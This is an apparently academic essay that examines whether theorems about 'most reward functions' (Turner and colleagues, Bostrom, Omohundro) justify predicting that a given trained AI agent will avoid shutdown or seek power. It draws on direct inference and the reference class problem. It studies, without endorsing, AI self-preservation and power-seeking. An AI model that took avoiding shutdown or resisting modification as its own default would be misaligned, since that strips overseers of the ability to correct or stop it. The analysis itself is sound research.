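# Inferring the Properties of One Trained Agent from a Prior over Reward Functions

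## What does it mean to infer one agent's properties from a prior over reward functions?

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes try to predict what a system will do from the range of goals it might have, before they know which goal it does have. Shutdown is the usual example. An agent can do nothing further towards its goal once it has shut down, so for a great many goals it pays to stay on, and some researchers conclude that a capable agent would probably avoid shutdown. Written out, the reasoning takes three lines:

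1. Most reward functions, under some distribution *D*, favour behaviour *B*.
2. This agent's objective is like a random draw from *D*.
3. So this agent will probably do *B*.

A reward function assigns a number to each state or outcome, and an agent that optimises it seeks a high total. The prior, *D*, is a probability distribution over which reward function the agent has, before we use any evidence about that agent. Once we specify *D* and the agent's environment, line 1 is a mathematical claim. Line 2, the sampling assumption, is a claim about one system and the process that produced it, so no theorem about reward functions can establish it. If 90% of reward functions under *D* favour *B* and line 2 holds, we should have 90% confidence in *B*. If line 2 fails, the 90% figure still correctly describes *D* but may be worthless for predicting what this agent will do.

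The word "most" in Line 1 also has no meaning until we choose a measure, which is a rule for assigning sizes to sets of reward functions. Counting reward functions isn't enough, because usually infinitely many of them fall on each side of a choice. Gallow proves in *Instrumental Divergence* that, for any one-off choice between two acts whose expected consequences differ, infinitely many possible desires make the first act more rational and infinitely many others make the second more rational. A probability distribution is a measure whose total is 1, so anyone who names *D* has chosen a measure.

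### States, actions and rewards

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a finite set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state. Those probabilities depend on the present state and action alone, whatever happened earlier. A policy, written π, tells the agent which action to take in each state. The discount rate γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, shrinks later rewards: a reward *t* steps away counts for γ^t times its face value. If the agent starts in state *s*₀ and passes through *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the value of its policy under the reward function *R* is the expected total

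V = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

An optimal policy for *R* is one that no other policy beats on this total, whatever the starting state.

With *n* states, a reward function is a list of *n* numbers, or a point in *n*-dimensional space. A set of reward functions is a region of that space, and *D* assigns the region a probability. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) work in this setting in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and their theorems are the best-known formal version of line 1. They use optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents and study how likely a given action is to be optimal when *R* is drawn from *D*.

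"Reward" is ambiguous once training enters the picture, and the ambiguity matters for line 2. The training reward is the signal that developers use to train a system. The learned objective is the objective, if any, that best describes what the trained agent pursues. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts an experiment with an agent that developers had trained to open chests with keys. In surroundings rich in keys, it took to collecting keys and ignored the chests. Someone who knew the training reward exactly would have mispredicted that agent. Turner and colleagues do not have to face this difference, because their agents are optimal for *R* by definition. Anyone who applies line 2 to a trained system does have to face it, since the draw in question must be of the learned objective. (Whether trained agents have anything that deserves the name is itself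 in dispute.)

### An agent at a junction

A small example makes the three lines concrete. An agent stands at a junction with four actions open to it. One leads to a shutdown state and the other three lead to room 1, room 2 and room 3. The agent stays forever in whichever state it enters and collects that state's reward at each step. If it enters state *x*, its total is

R(junction) + γR(x) + γ²R(x) + … = R(junction) + [γ/(1 − γ)] · R(x)

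The junction's own reward is the same whatever the agent does, and the multiplier is positive for any γ above 0. So the optimal choice is the state with the highest reward, and it doesn't depend on the discount rate.

If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore best with probability 1/4. Direct calculation gives the same answer. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and shutdown's reward is *x*, all three rooms have lower rewards with probability *x*³, and the average of *x*³ over the interval is 1/4. For any other continuous distribution, the probability of drawing less than *x* replaces *x*, and the integral is unchanged.

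Under this *D*, three quarters of reward functions favour avoiding shutdown (line 1). If we add the sampling assumption, an observer who knows nothing else about the agent should be 75% confident that it will enter a room.

The calculation doesn't require the four rewards to be independent. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines a "random agent" whose final goals are drawn from a distribution with a few stated properties. The important one here is symmetry, which means that swapping the values assigned to different outcomes doesn't change the probability of the assignment. A random agent also chooses evenly among tied options. Under these conditions, the probability of choosing shutdown is again exactly 1/4, even if the rewards are correlated. This result comes from the symmetry of *D*, not from examining any agent.

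The agent avoids shutdown with probability 3/4, but it also avoids room 2 with probability 3/4. Between shutdown and any single room, it is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow proposes counting one of *n* available acts as convergent in a weak sense if an agent with randomly sampled desires has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing it. No act at the junction passes this test, because each has exactly a 1/4 chance. Avoiding shutdown is likely only because it covers three of the four acts. In arguments about real systems, the rooms represent the many futures open to a running machine, and the 3/4 depends on treating those futures as separate places with separate rewards.

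### Drives, minds and convergent goals

The argument was made informally before it was made mathematically. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", including self-protection and the acquisition of resources. Omohundro defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so the claim is about default behavior, which a designer might counteract. He also held that "almost all systems" would come to protect their utility functions (roughly, their goals) from modification, though the summary of his argument doesn't specify a measure for "almost all".

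Around the same time, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised a picture of the space of possible minds. In a 2008 passage that Gallow quotes, he asks the reader to imagine a map on which "a tiny little circle contains all humans" and the rest is minds in general. He wanted to discourage people from expecting human motives in machines, and the picture works well for that. But it gives no reason to think that an engineering project is more likely to produce a mind from a larger region of the map, although it is easy to read it that way.

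In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the argument its standard form in two theses. One of these, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal the agent values for its own sake. Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi. The thesis covers only which combinations are possible and assigns no probabilities to goals. Bostrom adds in a note that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice.

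The instrumental convergence thesis introduces probability. It concerns instrumental values, which are things an agent wants because they help with something else. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He first claims that such values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across "a wide range of final goals" and situations. He then infers that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents." Thorstad and Gallow rightly separate these claims, since the first is about what would be useful given various goals and the second is about what agents will do.

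One of several changes between the halves is the step from what is useful to an agent to what it pursues. Gallow remarks that being a billionaire might well help with one's ends, but it does not follow that one will try to become a billionaire, since trying takes time and may fail. Similarly, Thorstad says that money would serve many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank because he has other goals too. The formal models deal with this difficulty by modelling choice directly. At the junction, they describe what an optimal agent does, all things considered, and *R* already accounts for every downside. This assumes that the agent optimises.

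The other change is from "a wide range" of goals to "likely", and formal models of choice do not remove it. A wide range of reward functions also favours shutdown at the junction, namely all those that give shutdown the highest reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, these functions make up a quarter of the space by volume. A wide range of goals is therefore not necessarily a probable one. Inferring what a given agent is likely to do requires a distribution over goals and a reason to think that the agent's goal comes from it.

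Gallow states the missing premise openly and grants it for the sake of argument. The premise is that, without careful planning, we should think of an artificial agent's desires as "sampled randomly from the space of all possible desires." He mentions, but sets aside, the worry that a system trained for some task may be more likely to want to do that task than to have any of the countless other desires it could have had. This worry seems reasonable, and the orthogonality thesis cannot resolve it, because a goal can be possible for an intelligent agent and still be a very improbable result of training.

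Bostrom presents convergence as one of at least three ways to predict a superintelligent agent's behavior. An observer can also predict it from the goal the designers meant to give the agent, if they are competent, or from the human original, if the agent is a digital copy of a human brain. Convergence is for cases where the observer lacks "detailed knowledge of an agent's final goals", and a broad prior looks more natural the less the observer knows about how the agent was built.

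In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares described the earlier arguments as intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and offered an early formal model. Turner and colleagues then proved theorems that, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, cover most reward functions under certain symmetry conditions. Krakovna and Kramar later moved the analysis from optimal policies to goals that fit an agent's training. *The Veto Variable* calls power-seeking "proven or measured" in the settings where proof and measurement are currently possible. The theorems about reward functions prove line 1.

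### Belief, frequency and yardstick

Papers in this literature use a distribution over reward functions for different purposes, sometimes within the same paper, and only some of those purposes are relevant to a particular agent.

The distribution can express a belief about one agent. Turner and colleagues introduce theirs as "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function", and give the example of someone who expects to deploy a system in a known environment but doesn't know the exact form of its rewards. Tarsney likewise uses a random agent to model ignorance about final goals. On this reading, nobody has to draw a reward function at random. The agent at the junction has one definite objective, and the 1/4 describes an observer's information about it, so the number should change when that information changes. In their discussion, Turner and colleagues say that we should expect an arbitrary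 reward function to favour power-seeking "in the absence of prior information", but that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that designers may still find this hard to do.

The distribution can instead describe how common different reward functions are among agents. Thorstad objects that facts about shuffled rewards reveal little about how any given agent will behave. He then offers what he considers the most natural reading of the theorems, which is that an agent that seeks shutdown could easily have ended up with other values, so if developers train many such agents, many of them will avoid shutdown. This is a claim about training that experiments could refute.

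A prior that gives reasonable beliefs about one agent may poorly describe how often a behaviour occurs across many agents. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 agents for the junction. If each learned objective is an independent draw from *D*, about 750 agents will enter a room, with a standard deviation of about 14. Suppose instead that the training method instils the same objective every time, and an observer has no idea which. The observer should still be 75% confident that any given agent will enter a room, but now either all 1,000 will or none will.

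The remaining use is as a yardstick, and here the distribution need not describe any agent. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over reward functions drawn from *D*, of how well an optimal agent could do from that state onwards:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

V* is the value of an optimal policy. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the state the agent already occupies, and the factor in front keeps POWER finite as γ approaches 1. With rewards uniform between 0 and 1, the junction has a POWER of 4/5, the expected maximum of four draws. Shutdown has 1/2, the expected value of a single draw. Each room also has 1/2, because it is a dead end like shutdown. POWER is therefore different from the probability of a choice. An agent that enters a room has no more POWER than one that shuts down, yet three quarters of reward functions favour some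 room.

POWER also depends on the choice of *D*. Turner and colleagues point out that shutdown has the maximum POWER if the distribution is concentrated on the reward function that is 1 at shutdown and 0 elsewhere. One can use uniform rewards to compare how well different states keep options open while rejecting the assumption that an agent's reward function is sampled from that distribution. Using the comparison to make a prediction about an agent requires an argument that the agent's objective is like a draw from the distribution.

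## What do the theorems about "most reward functions" prove?

At the junction, the figure of 3/4 came from a symmetric distribution over rewards. A lopsided distribution gives a different figure. If we put all the probability on a reward function that rewards only shutdown, every agent we draw shuts down. Turner and colleagues looked for a sense in which most reward functions favour staying on, whichever distribution we start from, and found one by comparing each reward function with its rearrangements, which assign the same rewards to different states. Their theorems are correct, but they are weaker than the word "most" suggests, because the rearrangements that make up the majority may together be improbable as goals.

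### Options as lists of visits

The construction begins by separating what an agent can do from what it is after. Fix a policy and a starting state, and add up the agent's expected visits to each state, discounting later visits exactly as we discount later rewards:

f = e(s₀) + γ·E[e(s₁)] + γ²·E[e(s₂)] + …

Here e(x) is a list with a 1 in the place of state x and 0 everywhere else. Turner and colleagues call f a visit distribution, although its entries add to 1/(1 − γ) rather than 1. Multiplying each entry of f by the reward of its state and adding the products gives the policy's value, V = f · R. Since f contains no rewards, the set of visit distributions available from a state describes the agent's options there before anyone specifies a goal.

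With γ = 0.9, an agent that goes from the junction into room 2 makes one visit to the junction and nine discounted visits to room 2. Four such lists of visit counts are possible from the junction, one for each end state. An optimal agent takes the path whose list gives the highest total when each count is multiplied by the reward for that state.

The theorems can ignore "dominated" options, which are never uniquely best under any reward function. For example, if an agent can settle in either of two states, alternating between them earns a weighted average of the two rewards, which is never higher than the reward for settling in the better one.

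The optimality probability of an action is the probability that, for a reward function *R* drawn from *D*, at least one optimal policy takes that action. When several actions tie for optimal, each of them counts, so these probabilities can add up to more than 1. If *D* always yields the reward function that is 0 everywhere, each of the four actions at the junction has an optimality probability of 1.

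### Swapping rewards between states

A permutation φ moves rewards around among the states, and the orbit of *R* is the set of all reward functions that such moves can produce from it. Take end-state rewards of 10, 7, 4 and 1, and leave the junction's own reward alone, since it never affects the choice. The four rewards can go to the four end states in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of them, because the other rewards can then go to the rooms in 3 × 2 × 1 ways. In the remaining 18, some room gets it. (The formal definition shuffles all five states. If the junction's reward differs from the other four, there are 120 arrangements, 30 of which favour shutdown, so the share is still a quarter.)

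Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting inside each orbit. Let A and B be two sets of options. B is at least as good as A for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many functions strictly favour B as strictly favour A. Indifferent functions are not counted, and an even split is enough, so "most" can mean half of the functions counted. Because the condition must hold in every orbit, it doesn't depend on how probable one orbit is compared with another.

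Listing an orbit is hopeless in an environment of any size, and the theorems avoid it by using symmetry. Suppose that B contains a copy of A. This means that some permutation φ, which swaps states in pairs or leaves them in place, turns every option in A into an option in B. Write φA for the set of copies, and V_A(R) for the highest total that any option in A earns under *R*. If *R* strictly favours A, then

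V_B(φR) ≥ V_φA(φR) = V_A(R) > V_B(R) ≥ V_φA(R) = V_A(φR)

Both "≥" steps hold because B includes the copies. The first equality holds because moving the options and the rewards together leaves every total unchanged, and the strict inequality is our assumption about *R*. The last equality holds because φ undoes itself, so swapping the rewards has the same effect as swapping the options. Together, these steps show that φR strictly favours B.

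If a reward function R favours A, then φR is in the same orbit and favours B. No two functions share the same φR, because applying φ again recovers the original. So at least as many functions in the orbit favour B as favour A. If the agent also has options outside both sets, the theorem needs a further condition, roughly that those options involve different states from those in A and B.

At the junction, let φ swap shutdown with room 1. It turns the six arrangements that put the 10 on shutdown into the six that put it on room 1. This proves that at least as many arrangements put the 10 on a room as on shutdown, but it doesn't yet prove that the split is 18 to 6.

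The argument also covers distributions over reward functions, since a permutation can rearrange those too. If rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, rearranging them does not change the distribution. Its orbit then has one member, so the inequality must hold for that distribution itself.

### How much POWER a state has

The same method applies to POWER, the average over *D* of how well an optimal agent could do from a state onwards. In a small environment of their own, with rewards uniform between 0 and 1, Turner and colleagues calculate it for three states:

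| What the agent can do from the state | POWER |
|---|---|
| Only stay there | 1/2 |
| Stay, or alternate with a neighbour that always sends it back | (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ) |
| Stay, or move to a neighbour and remain there | 2/3 |

One uniform draw averages 1/2, and the larger of two averages 2/3. In the middle row, the agent gets the better of two states on every odd step but returns to its starting state on every even step, whatever it chose. POWER in that row therefore falls from about 2/3 when γ is near 0 to 7/12 when γ is near 1. The three states keep the same order at every discount rate in between.

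That order depends on the uniform distribution, and a distribution that gives reward only at the dead end reverses it. The general result instead compares states across the orbit of any bounded distribution. If one state's options contain a copy of another's, excluding the other's dominated options, the first state has at least as much POWER under most members of that orbit. If neither set contains a copy of the other, this result does not rank the states. Tarsney likewise concludes that we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals.

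An optimal agent can also be more likely to go to a state with less POWER. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can go north, to a state with three long-run options, or north-east, to a state with two of the same three. With rewards drawn from a uniform distribution and γ approaching 1, the northern state has a POWER of 3/4 and the north-eastern state 2/3. Yet north is optimal with probability 1/3 and north-east with probability 2/3, because going north is a detour whenever the best of the three options is one of the two that both states can reach. Since optimal agents don't tend to move to high-POWER states in every environment, anyone who defines power-seeking as moving to such states still has to prove that optimal agents tend to do it.

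POWER can also overstate what an agent can achieve, because it assumes that the agent can find its best policy. By that standard, a reader has the power to win the lottery, since some policy picks the winning ticket. The same paper offers a variant that averages over the best policies the agent knows how to find. Under this variant, a limited agent can have more power in a state with fewer options, if the extra options elsewhere require actions that it will almost certainly never discover.

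### The result about shutdown

The theorem about shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward over an endless future, the limiting case γ = 1. Rewards collected on the way to a destination don't affect this average, which depends on the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. In the simplest case, the agent reaches one state and stays there.

For such agents, Turner and colleagues prove that whichever resting place one picks, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else, provided that the agent can reach at least one other resting place. With two or more alternatives, the majority is strict in at least some orbits. For example, a robot that could idle forever in the centre of a room will tend not to settle there, though it may well cross that spot.

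Shutdown differs because the agent cannot leave it. An agent can end up elsewhere only if it never enters the terminal state, so average-optimal agents tend to avoid that state. In Pac-Man, one wrong turn takes the player into a ghost and a "game over" screen that never changes, while staying alive keeps thousands of other long-run patterns available. Under most reward functions, it is therefore average-optimal not to die immediately, even though hardly any of those functions resemble the game's real score.

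The theorems require substantial conditions. The environment must be a finite Markov decision process whose state the agent can fully observe, the agent must be exactly optimal, and the model must represent shutdown as a terminal state, with other states available where the agent can remain. The result also depends on a long horizon. Suppose the three rooms at the junction lie behind a single corridor, and that all rewards, including the corridor's, are drawn independently from one continuous distribution. An agent with γ near 0 compares only shutdown with the corridor, so it avoids shutdown with probability 1/2. As γ approaches 1, the corridor's reward stops mattering and the probability rises to 3/4. Turner and colleagues left to future work the link between the average-reward result and the behaviour of optimal agents at discount rates just below 1. They only conjectured that such agents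 would accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

### Retargeting without optimality

Trained agents are rarely optimal, but the counting argument does not require optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces it with a weaker condition. Let p(B | θ) be the probability that a procedure picks an outcome in B when its parameter, such as its reward function, is θ. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some permutation turns every parameter setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. The argument then pairs settings as before.

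They also proved a lower bound on the size of the majority. Suppose that *n* permutations each turn the settings that favour A into settings that favour B, and that no two permutations produce the same setting. Then the settings that favour B contain *n* separate copies of the group that favours A, so they outnumber that group by at least *n* to 1 in every orbit. At the junction, swapping shutdown with room 1, room 2 and room 3 in turn converts the six arrangements that favour shutdown into three separate groups of six. These make up all 18 arrangements that favour a room, so the majority is 3 to 1.

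Turner and Tadepalli illustrate how broadly the result applies with a simplified Pac-Man whose three outcomes are death, a cherry and an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes.

- A utility maximiser survives in four of the six.
- A utility *minimiser* also survives in four.
- An agent that picks outcomes with probability proportional to the exponential of their utility survives with a probability above 0.99 in four arrangements and below 0.01 in two.
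- A satisficer, which chooses evenly among all outcomes worth at least 3, favours survival in two arrangements and is evenly split in four.

The minimiser is the most instructive of these. It does as badly as it can by its own utility function, yet it avoids the ghost in as many arrangements as the maximiser. Survival is more common because it covers two of the three outcomes, not because the agent is competent. The satisficer shows how weak a claim about "most" can be, since four of its six arrangements give no preference. Even a procedure that ignores utilities and picks an outcome at random trivially satisfies the formal condition, because no setting makes death more likely than survival.

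Turner and Tadepalli describe a procedure that is not retargetable because it always chooses death, whatever the utilities. Rearranging the utilities doesn't change its choice, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Whether a training method behaves more like the maximiser or more like this procedure is an empirical question.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The extended example is an Atari game in which a player climbs ladders, dodges traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game was difficult for a long time for reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding what it does, because it gives points so rarely. The player starts in one room with five possible actions: up, down, left, right and jump.

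Suppose the reward function scores the opening action and the agent picks the highest-scoring one. There are four alternatives to "down", so the majority against "down" is 4 to 1. Now suppose the reward function scores the screen visible after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the player has left the first room, because scores, inventories and locations can then vary in many more combinations. The majority for leaving is at least the number of screens possible after leaving divided by the number possible after staying, rounded down.

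These two ways of scoring can favour different actions. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that the player will die unless it goes down the ladder at once. If the reward depends on the opening action, most rearrangements favour one of the four fatal actions. If it depends on later outcomes, most favour "down", because nearly all the outcomes require the player to be alive. Both counts are valid. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful in practice, which seems right for systems that people build to bring about results. That is still a judgement about what an agent's objective scores, and the theorem takes this as given.

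Turner and Tadepalli's argument about learning algorithms uses a reward that depends on which items the player holds at the end. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, could not learn to leave the first room, so no reshuffling of the item rewards would make it leave. An algorithm able to explore three more rooms could bring back a sword. If it stays in the first room because a key is worth more than a sword, swapping the two values makes it leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much more thoroughly, should be even easier to redirect. Turner and Tadepalli base this argument on how well each algorithm explores, and did not train agents of their own.

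They also speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, because a useful training method can produce agents for many different tasks. If so, the tendency towards survival and keeping many options open would strengthen as training methods improve. This is plausible, but a developer who can train a system to do almost anything can also train it to stop when asked, and retargetability alone doesn't indicate whether the developer will do so.

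In this setting, the theorem links the retargetability of the training process to power-seeking by the trained policy. It requires only that rearranging the training reward would redirect what the trained agent does, so the learned objective doesn't have to match the training reward. This improves on the optimal-policy theorems, but the result is still only about most settings of the training reward. To apply it to one system, we would still need a sampling assumption, this time about the training reward. We would have to treat the developers' choice as a random draw from an orbit.

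### From a majority to one agent

Turner and colleagues point out that their results apply to individual reward functions as well as to distributions, and that they don't depend on our being unsure what the agent will optimise. Both points are true but easy to misread. If we know that an agent's reward function assigns 10 to shutdown and 7, 4 and 1 to the rooms, we know the agent will shut down. The theorem still holds for this function, because it compares how many rearrangements of the four rewards favour a room with how many favour shutdown, and 18 of the 24 favour a room. We can't use it to infer which of the 24 the agent has.

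An observer who doesn't know the arrangement needs to know how probable each one is. According to a footnote, the definition of "most" gives each orbit "the counting measure", which weights every member equally, but some members may be "more empirically likely to be specified" than others. Suppose developers are nine times as likely to produce any given one of the 6 arrangements that favour shutdown as any given one of the 18 that favour a room. The weights are then 6 × 9 = 54 against 18, so the probability of shutdown is 75%, even though only a quarter of the arrangements favour it.

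A nine-to-one ratio is not unreasonably high when developers are trying to build a machine that turns off when asked. But if a good reward function is hard enough to specify, the weights could be closer to even or could tilt the other way. How closely a trained system reflects its developers' aims is an engineering question that a theorem about orbits cannot settle.

Considering only realistic reward functions doesn't necessarily make the counting argument work either. Turner and Tadepalli let users of their theorem choose the set of admissible settings, but the permuted settings must belong to that set too. Suppose developers would only consider functions that give high reward for shutdown on request. Swapping shutdown's reward with a room's then produces a function they would never use, so the proof can't count it as the original function's partner.

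A majority for each of several behaviours also doesn't imply a majority for all of them together. At the junction, 18 of the 24 arrangements favour avoiding shutdown, 18 favour avoiding room 1, and the same is true of rooms 2 and 3, but no arrangement favours avoiding all four. Turner and colleagues likewise note in another footnote that the distributions under which one state has less POWER than a second need not be the ones under which the second has less than a third. This matters for arguments that link several tendencies, because even if 60% of an orbit favoured survival, 60% favoured gathering resources and 60% favoured resisting modification, there might be no member that favoured all three.

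The theorems also do not address harm to people. POWER measures what an agent could achieve in its environment, and its inventors wrote in 2021 that they did not yet formally understand when agents that seek it tend to disempower others. They also stated that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The 2022 paper lists cases in which its results would give no cause for concern, such as an AI aligned with human interests or a decision procedure that is not retargetable. Thorstad calls the 2021 framework the "Orbital Markov Model" and reports that most later power-seeking theorems build on it. He argues that it falls well short of supporting predictions of catastrophe.

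### Turner's later view

Alexander Turner, the lead author of both papers, has since become one of the sharpest critics of using them as evidence about real systems. His view was already changing in 2022, when he and Tadepalli warned in a footnote to their paper that reward is used to update a network during training, which does not ensure that the trained agent will pursue reward in new situations.

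In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post on the earlier theorems. He called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", and said it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. At the time, he still recommended the retargetability paper as a more realistic treatment.

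By the following spring he had dropped the distinction. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) describes himself as something of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments and names both papers as examples. He argues that in modern methods, reward roughly sets how strongly each piece of experience changes the network, and that researchers slip from "we trained it with this reward" to "it seeks this reward" without evidence. He writes that this confusion led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking.

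This undermines the use of *R* as a stand-in for the training reward, but not the proofs. It also leaves open whether *R* could instead be an objective that the agent represents and plans with. Turner has allowed that we can learn something interesting about such agents from the theorems. The mathematics would apply to them, at least approximately, if they planned well. But we would still need a reason to think that training is equally likely to give them any objective in an orbit, and his remarks about what reward does during training don't provide one.

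Turner's critics say that he generalised too far from one style of training. In the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, one reader objected that some systems, such as programs built on the AlphaGo design, do optimise reward directly by searching through possible futures and scoring them. Turner replied that most of the optimisation in AlphaZero does not come from searching on the reward signal itself, and the other side answered that a long enough search would converge on the true reward. Another commenter argued that leading systems had already moved past the method Turner had in mind, in which developers train a language model on text and then adjust it lightly with human feedback.

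The essay had excluded systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous. A reader asked about very long training on outcomes, meant to produce agents that pursue goals across many circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be dangerous, because developers who train for agency may well succeed, but said it still wasn't obvious to him that such training would lead to disaster by default.

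## When does a fact about most members of a class support a conclusion about one member?

Eighteen of the 24 arrangements at the junction favour a room. To turn that count into a forecast about one agent, we have to carry a proportion over from a class to a member of it. People do this constantly when they price insurance, forecast the weather or diagnose illness, and philosophers of probability call it direct inference. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, gives a homely example. If 5% of dogs have fleas, and Flint is a dog, then in some circumstances we may put the probability that Flint has fleas at 0.05. The general form is:

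1. A proportion *r* of the Gs are F.
2. This individual is a G.
3. So, unless something else we know defeats the inference, the probability that this individual is F is *r*.

Most of the philosophical dispute is about the "unless" clause.

A bolder version, the statistical syllogism, ends in a belief instead of a probability. In *Probable Probabilities* (2007), Pollock says roughly that if more than half of the Gs are F, learning that something is a G gives us a reason to believe that it is F, and that this reason gets stronger as the proportion rises. He explains in *Defeasible Reasoning* that lotteries are a problem for this version. Each of a million tickets will almost certainly lose, so we have an equally good reason to believe of every ticket that it will lose, though we know that one will win. Pollock answers that we should not believe this of any ticket, only that each is very unlikely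 to win. The same problem arises at a junction with a million exits, so it is safer to stay with probabilities.

Pollock also distinguishes probabilities about a kind of thing from probabilities about an individual. Suppose 9% of cars of some model have defective door locks. If a mechanic finds a defective lock on one of them, the probability for that car becomes 1, but the figure for the model stays at 9%. A count over an orbit is like the 9%, because nothing we learn about a particular agent changes it.

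### Two true frequencies, one person

Suppose a town has 100 runners, 80 of whom will live to 85, and 100 smokers, 30 of whom will. Maria runs and smokes. She has an 80% chance of reaching 85 based on the frequency among runners, but a 30% chance based on the frequency among smokers. Both frequencies are correct. If ten people in the town do both, anywhere from none to all ten could reach 85 without changing either figure. The reference class problem is that everyone belongs to many classes, and the frequencies in those classes can support conflicting conclusions about the same person.

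Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. Reliable statistics on people who both run and smoke would therefore override those for runners and those for smokers. Without them, Reichenbach's advice is to make no judgement, because neither of the remaining classes is narrower than the other. Thorn thinks we can sometimes do better. If the frequencies in those two classes are 0.4 and 0.6 and we have no other relevant statistics, it seems reasonable to put the probability somewhere between them.

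A great deal hangs on having no other relevant statistics. Pollock raises the case of a patient who tests positive on two unrelated tests for a rare disease. Suppose that 1% of people have the disease, as do 40% of those who test positive on test A and 60% of those who test positive on test B. If the tests make their errors independently, the odds that the patient has the disease are

(40/60) × (60/40) ÷ (1/99) = 99 to 1

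The probability is 99%, far above either frequency, because each test has separately raised it from 1%.

If we always prefer the narrowest class, we end up with the class that contains only Maria, where the frequency is either 0 or 1 and we don't know which. As Thorn describes it, Henry Kyburg addressed this problem by stating frequencies as ranges. A narrower class then defeats the inference from a broader one unless the broader class's range lies wholly inside the narrower one's. If a quarter of Californians have degrees, and all we know about southern Californians is that between 10% and 40% do, we can still use 25% for someone from San Diego. The range for the class containing only Maria is 0 to 1, which includes every other range, so that class never defeats an inference from a broader one.

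Pollock's rule is that a fact about an individual defeats the inference if F is less common among the Gs that share that fact. Thorn argues that both rules allow some inferences they should block. The rules also need some limit on which classes count. For example, the class containing Flint and all the dachshunds that die before twelve is very narrow, and hardly any of its members reach twelve, but that is no reason to expect Flint to die young. Kyburg and Pollock both exclude such classes by requiring "projectible" properties, roughly those suited to generalisation. Pollock admits that no one has a good analysis of projectibility.

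Kyburg's rule is the most favourable one for the argument from reward functions. An agent's objective at the junction belongs to the class of all 24 arrangements, exactly 3/4 of which favour a room. It also belongs to the narrower class of objectives that its training could have produced. If we know nothing about the share in that narrower class, we can use 3/4. But even a rough estimate of that share can rule this out. An observer with good grounds for thinking that such training produces room-favouring objectives between 20% and 60% of the time can no longer use 3/4.

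Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects versions of all the main interpretations of probability. These include frequentism, which identifies probabilities with frequencies in a class, and views that treat probabilities as degrees of belief or as physical tendencies. Some versions escape the problem, such as a subjectivism that permits any consistent set of beliefs. Hájek calls these "no-theory theories" because they leave it obscure why probability should guide anyone's reasoning or action. He proposes treating conditional probability as basic. Maria then has one probability of reaching 85 given that she runs and another given that she smokes, and the two don't conflict. He concedes that this doesn't settle which of them she should use when she buys a pension. Similarly, an observer of the agent at the junction can accept that the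 probability of a room given *D* is 3/4, but still has to decide whether *D* is the right thing to condition on.

### How the individual was picked

Sometimes no narrower class is available and the inference still fails. Kyburg (1989), in *Beyond Specificity*, describes a room with ten cages. Nine of them each hold one sparrow and two penguins, and the tenth holds 171 sparrows and two penguins. Of the 200 birds, 180 can fly, which is 90%. Someone now picks a cage at random and then picks a bird at random from that cage. The probability that this bird can fly is

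(9/10 × 1/3) + (1/10 × 171/173) ≈ 0.40

Most of the birds in the room can fly, but this one probably can't. We can't fix the mistake by looking for a narrower class. As Kyburg points out, we know of no group of birds in the room that includes this one and consists mostly of non-fliers, since for all we know it came from the crowded tenth cage. We have to consider how the bird was chosen, because each sparrow in that cage had a much smaller chance of being picked than a bird in any other cage.

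Training also selects in stages. Developers choose a task, data and a reward signal, and a training run then produces an objective, if it produces one at all. Counting reward functions is like counting the birds in the room. If nearly all the objectives that favour staying on come from set-ups that developers seldom use, the count will be as misleading as the 90%. With different numbers, the count could mislead in the other direction, so this does not show that trained agents will accept shutdown.

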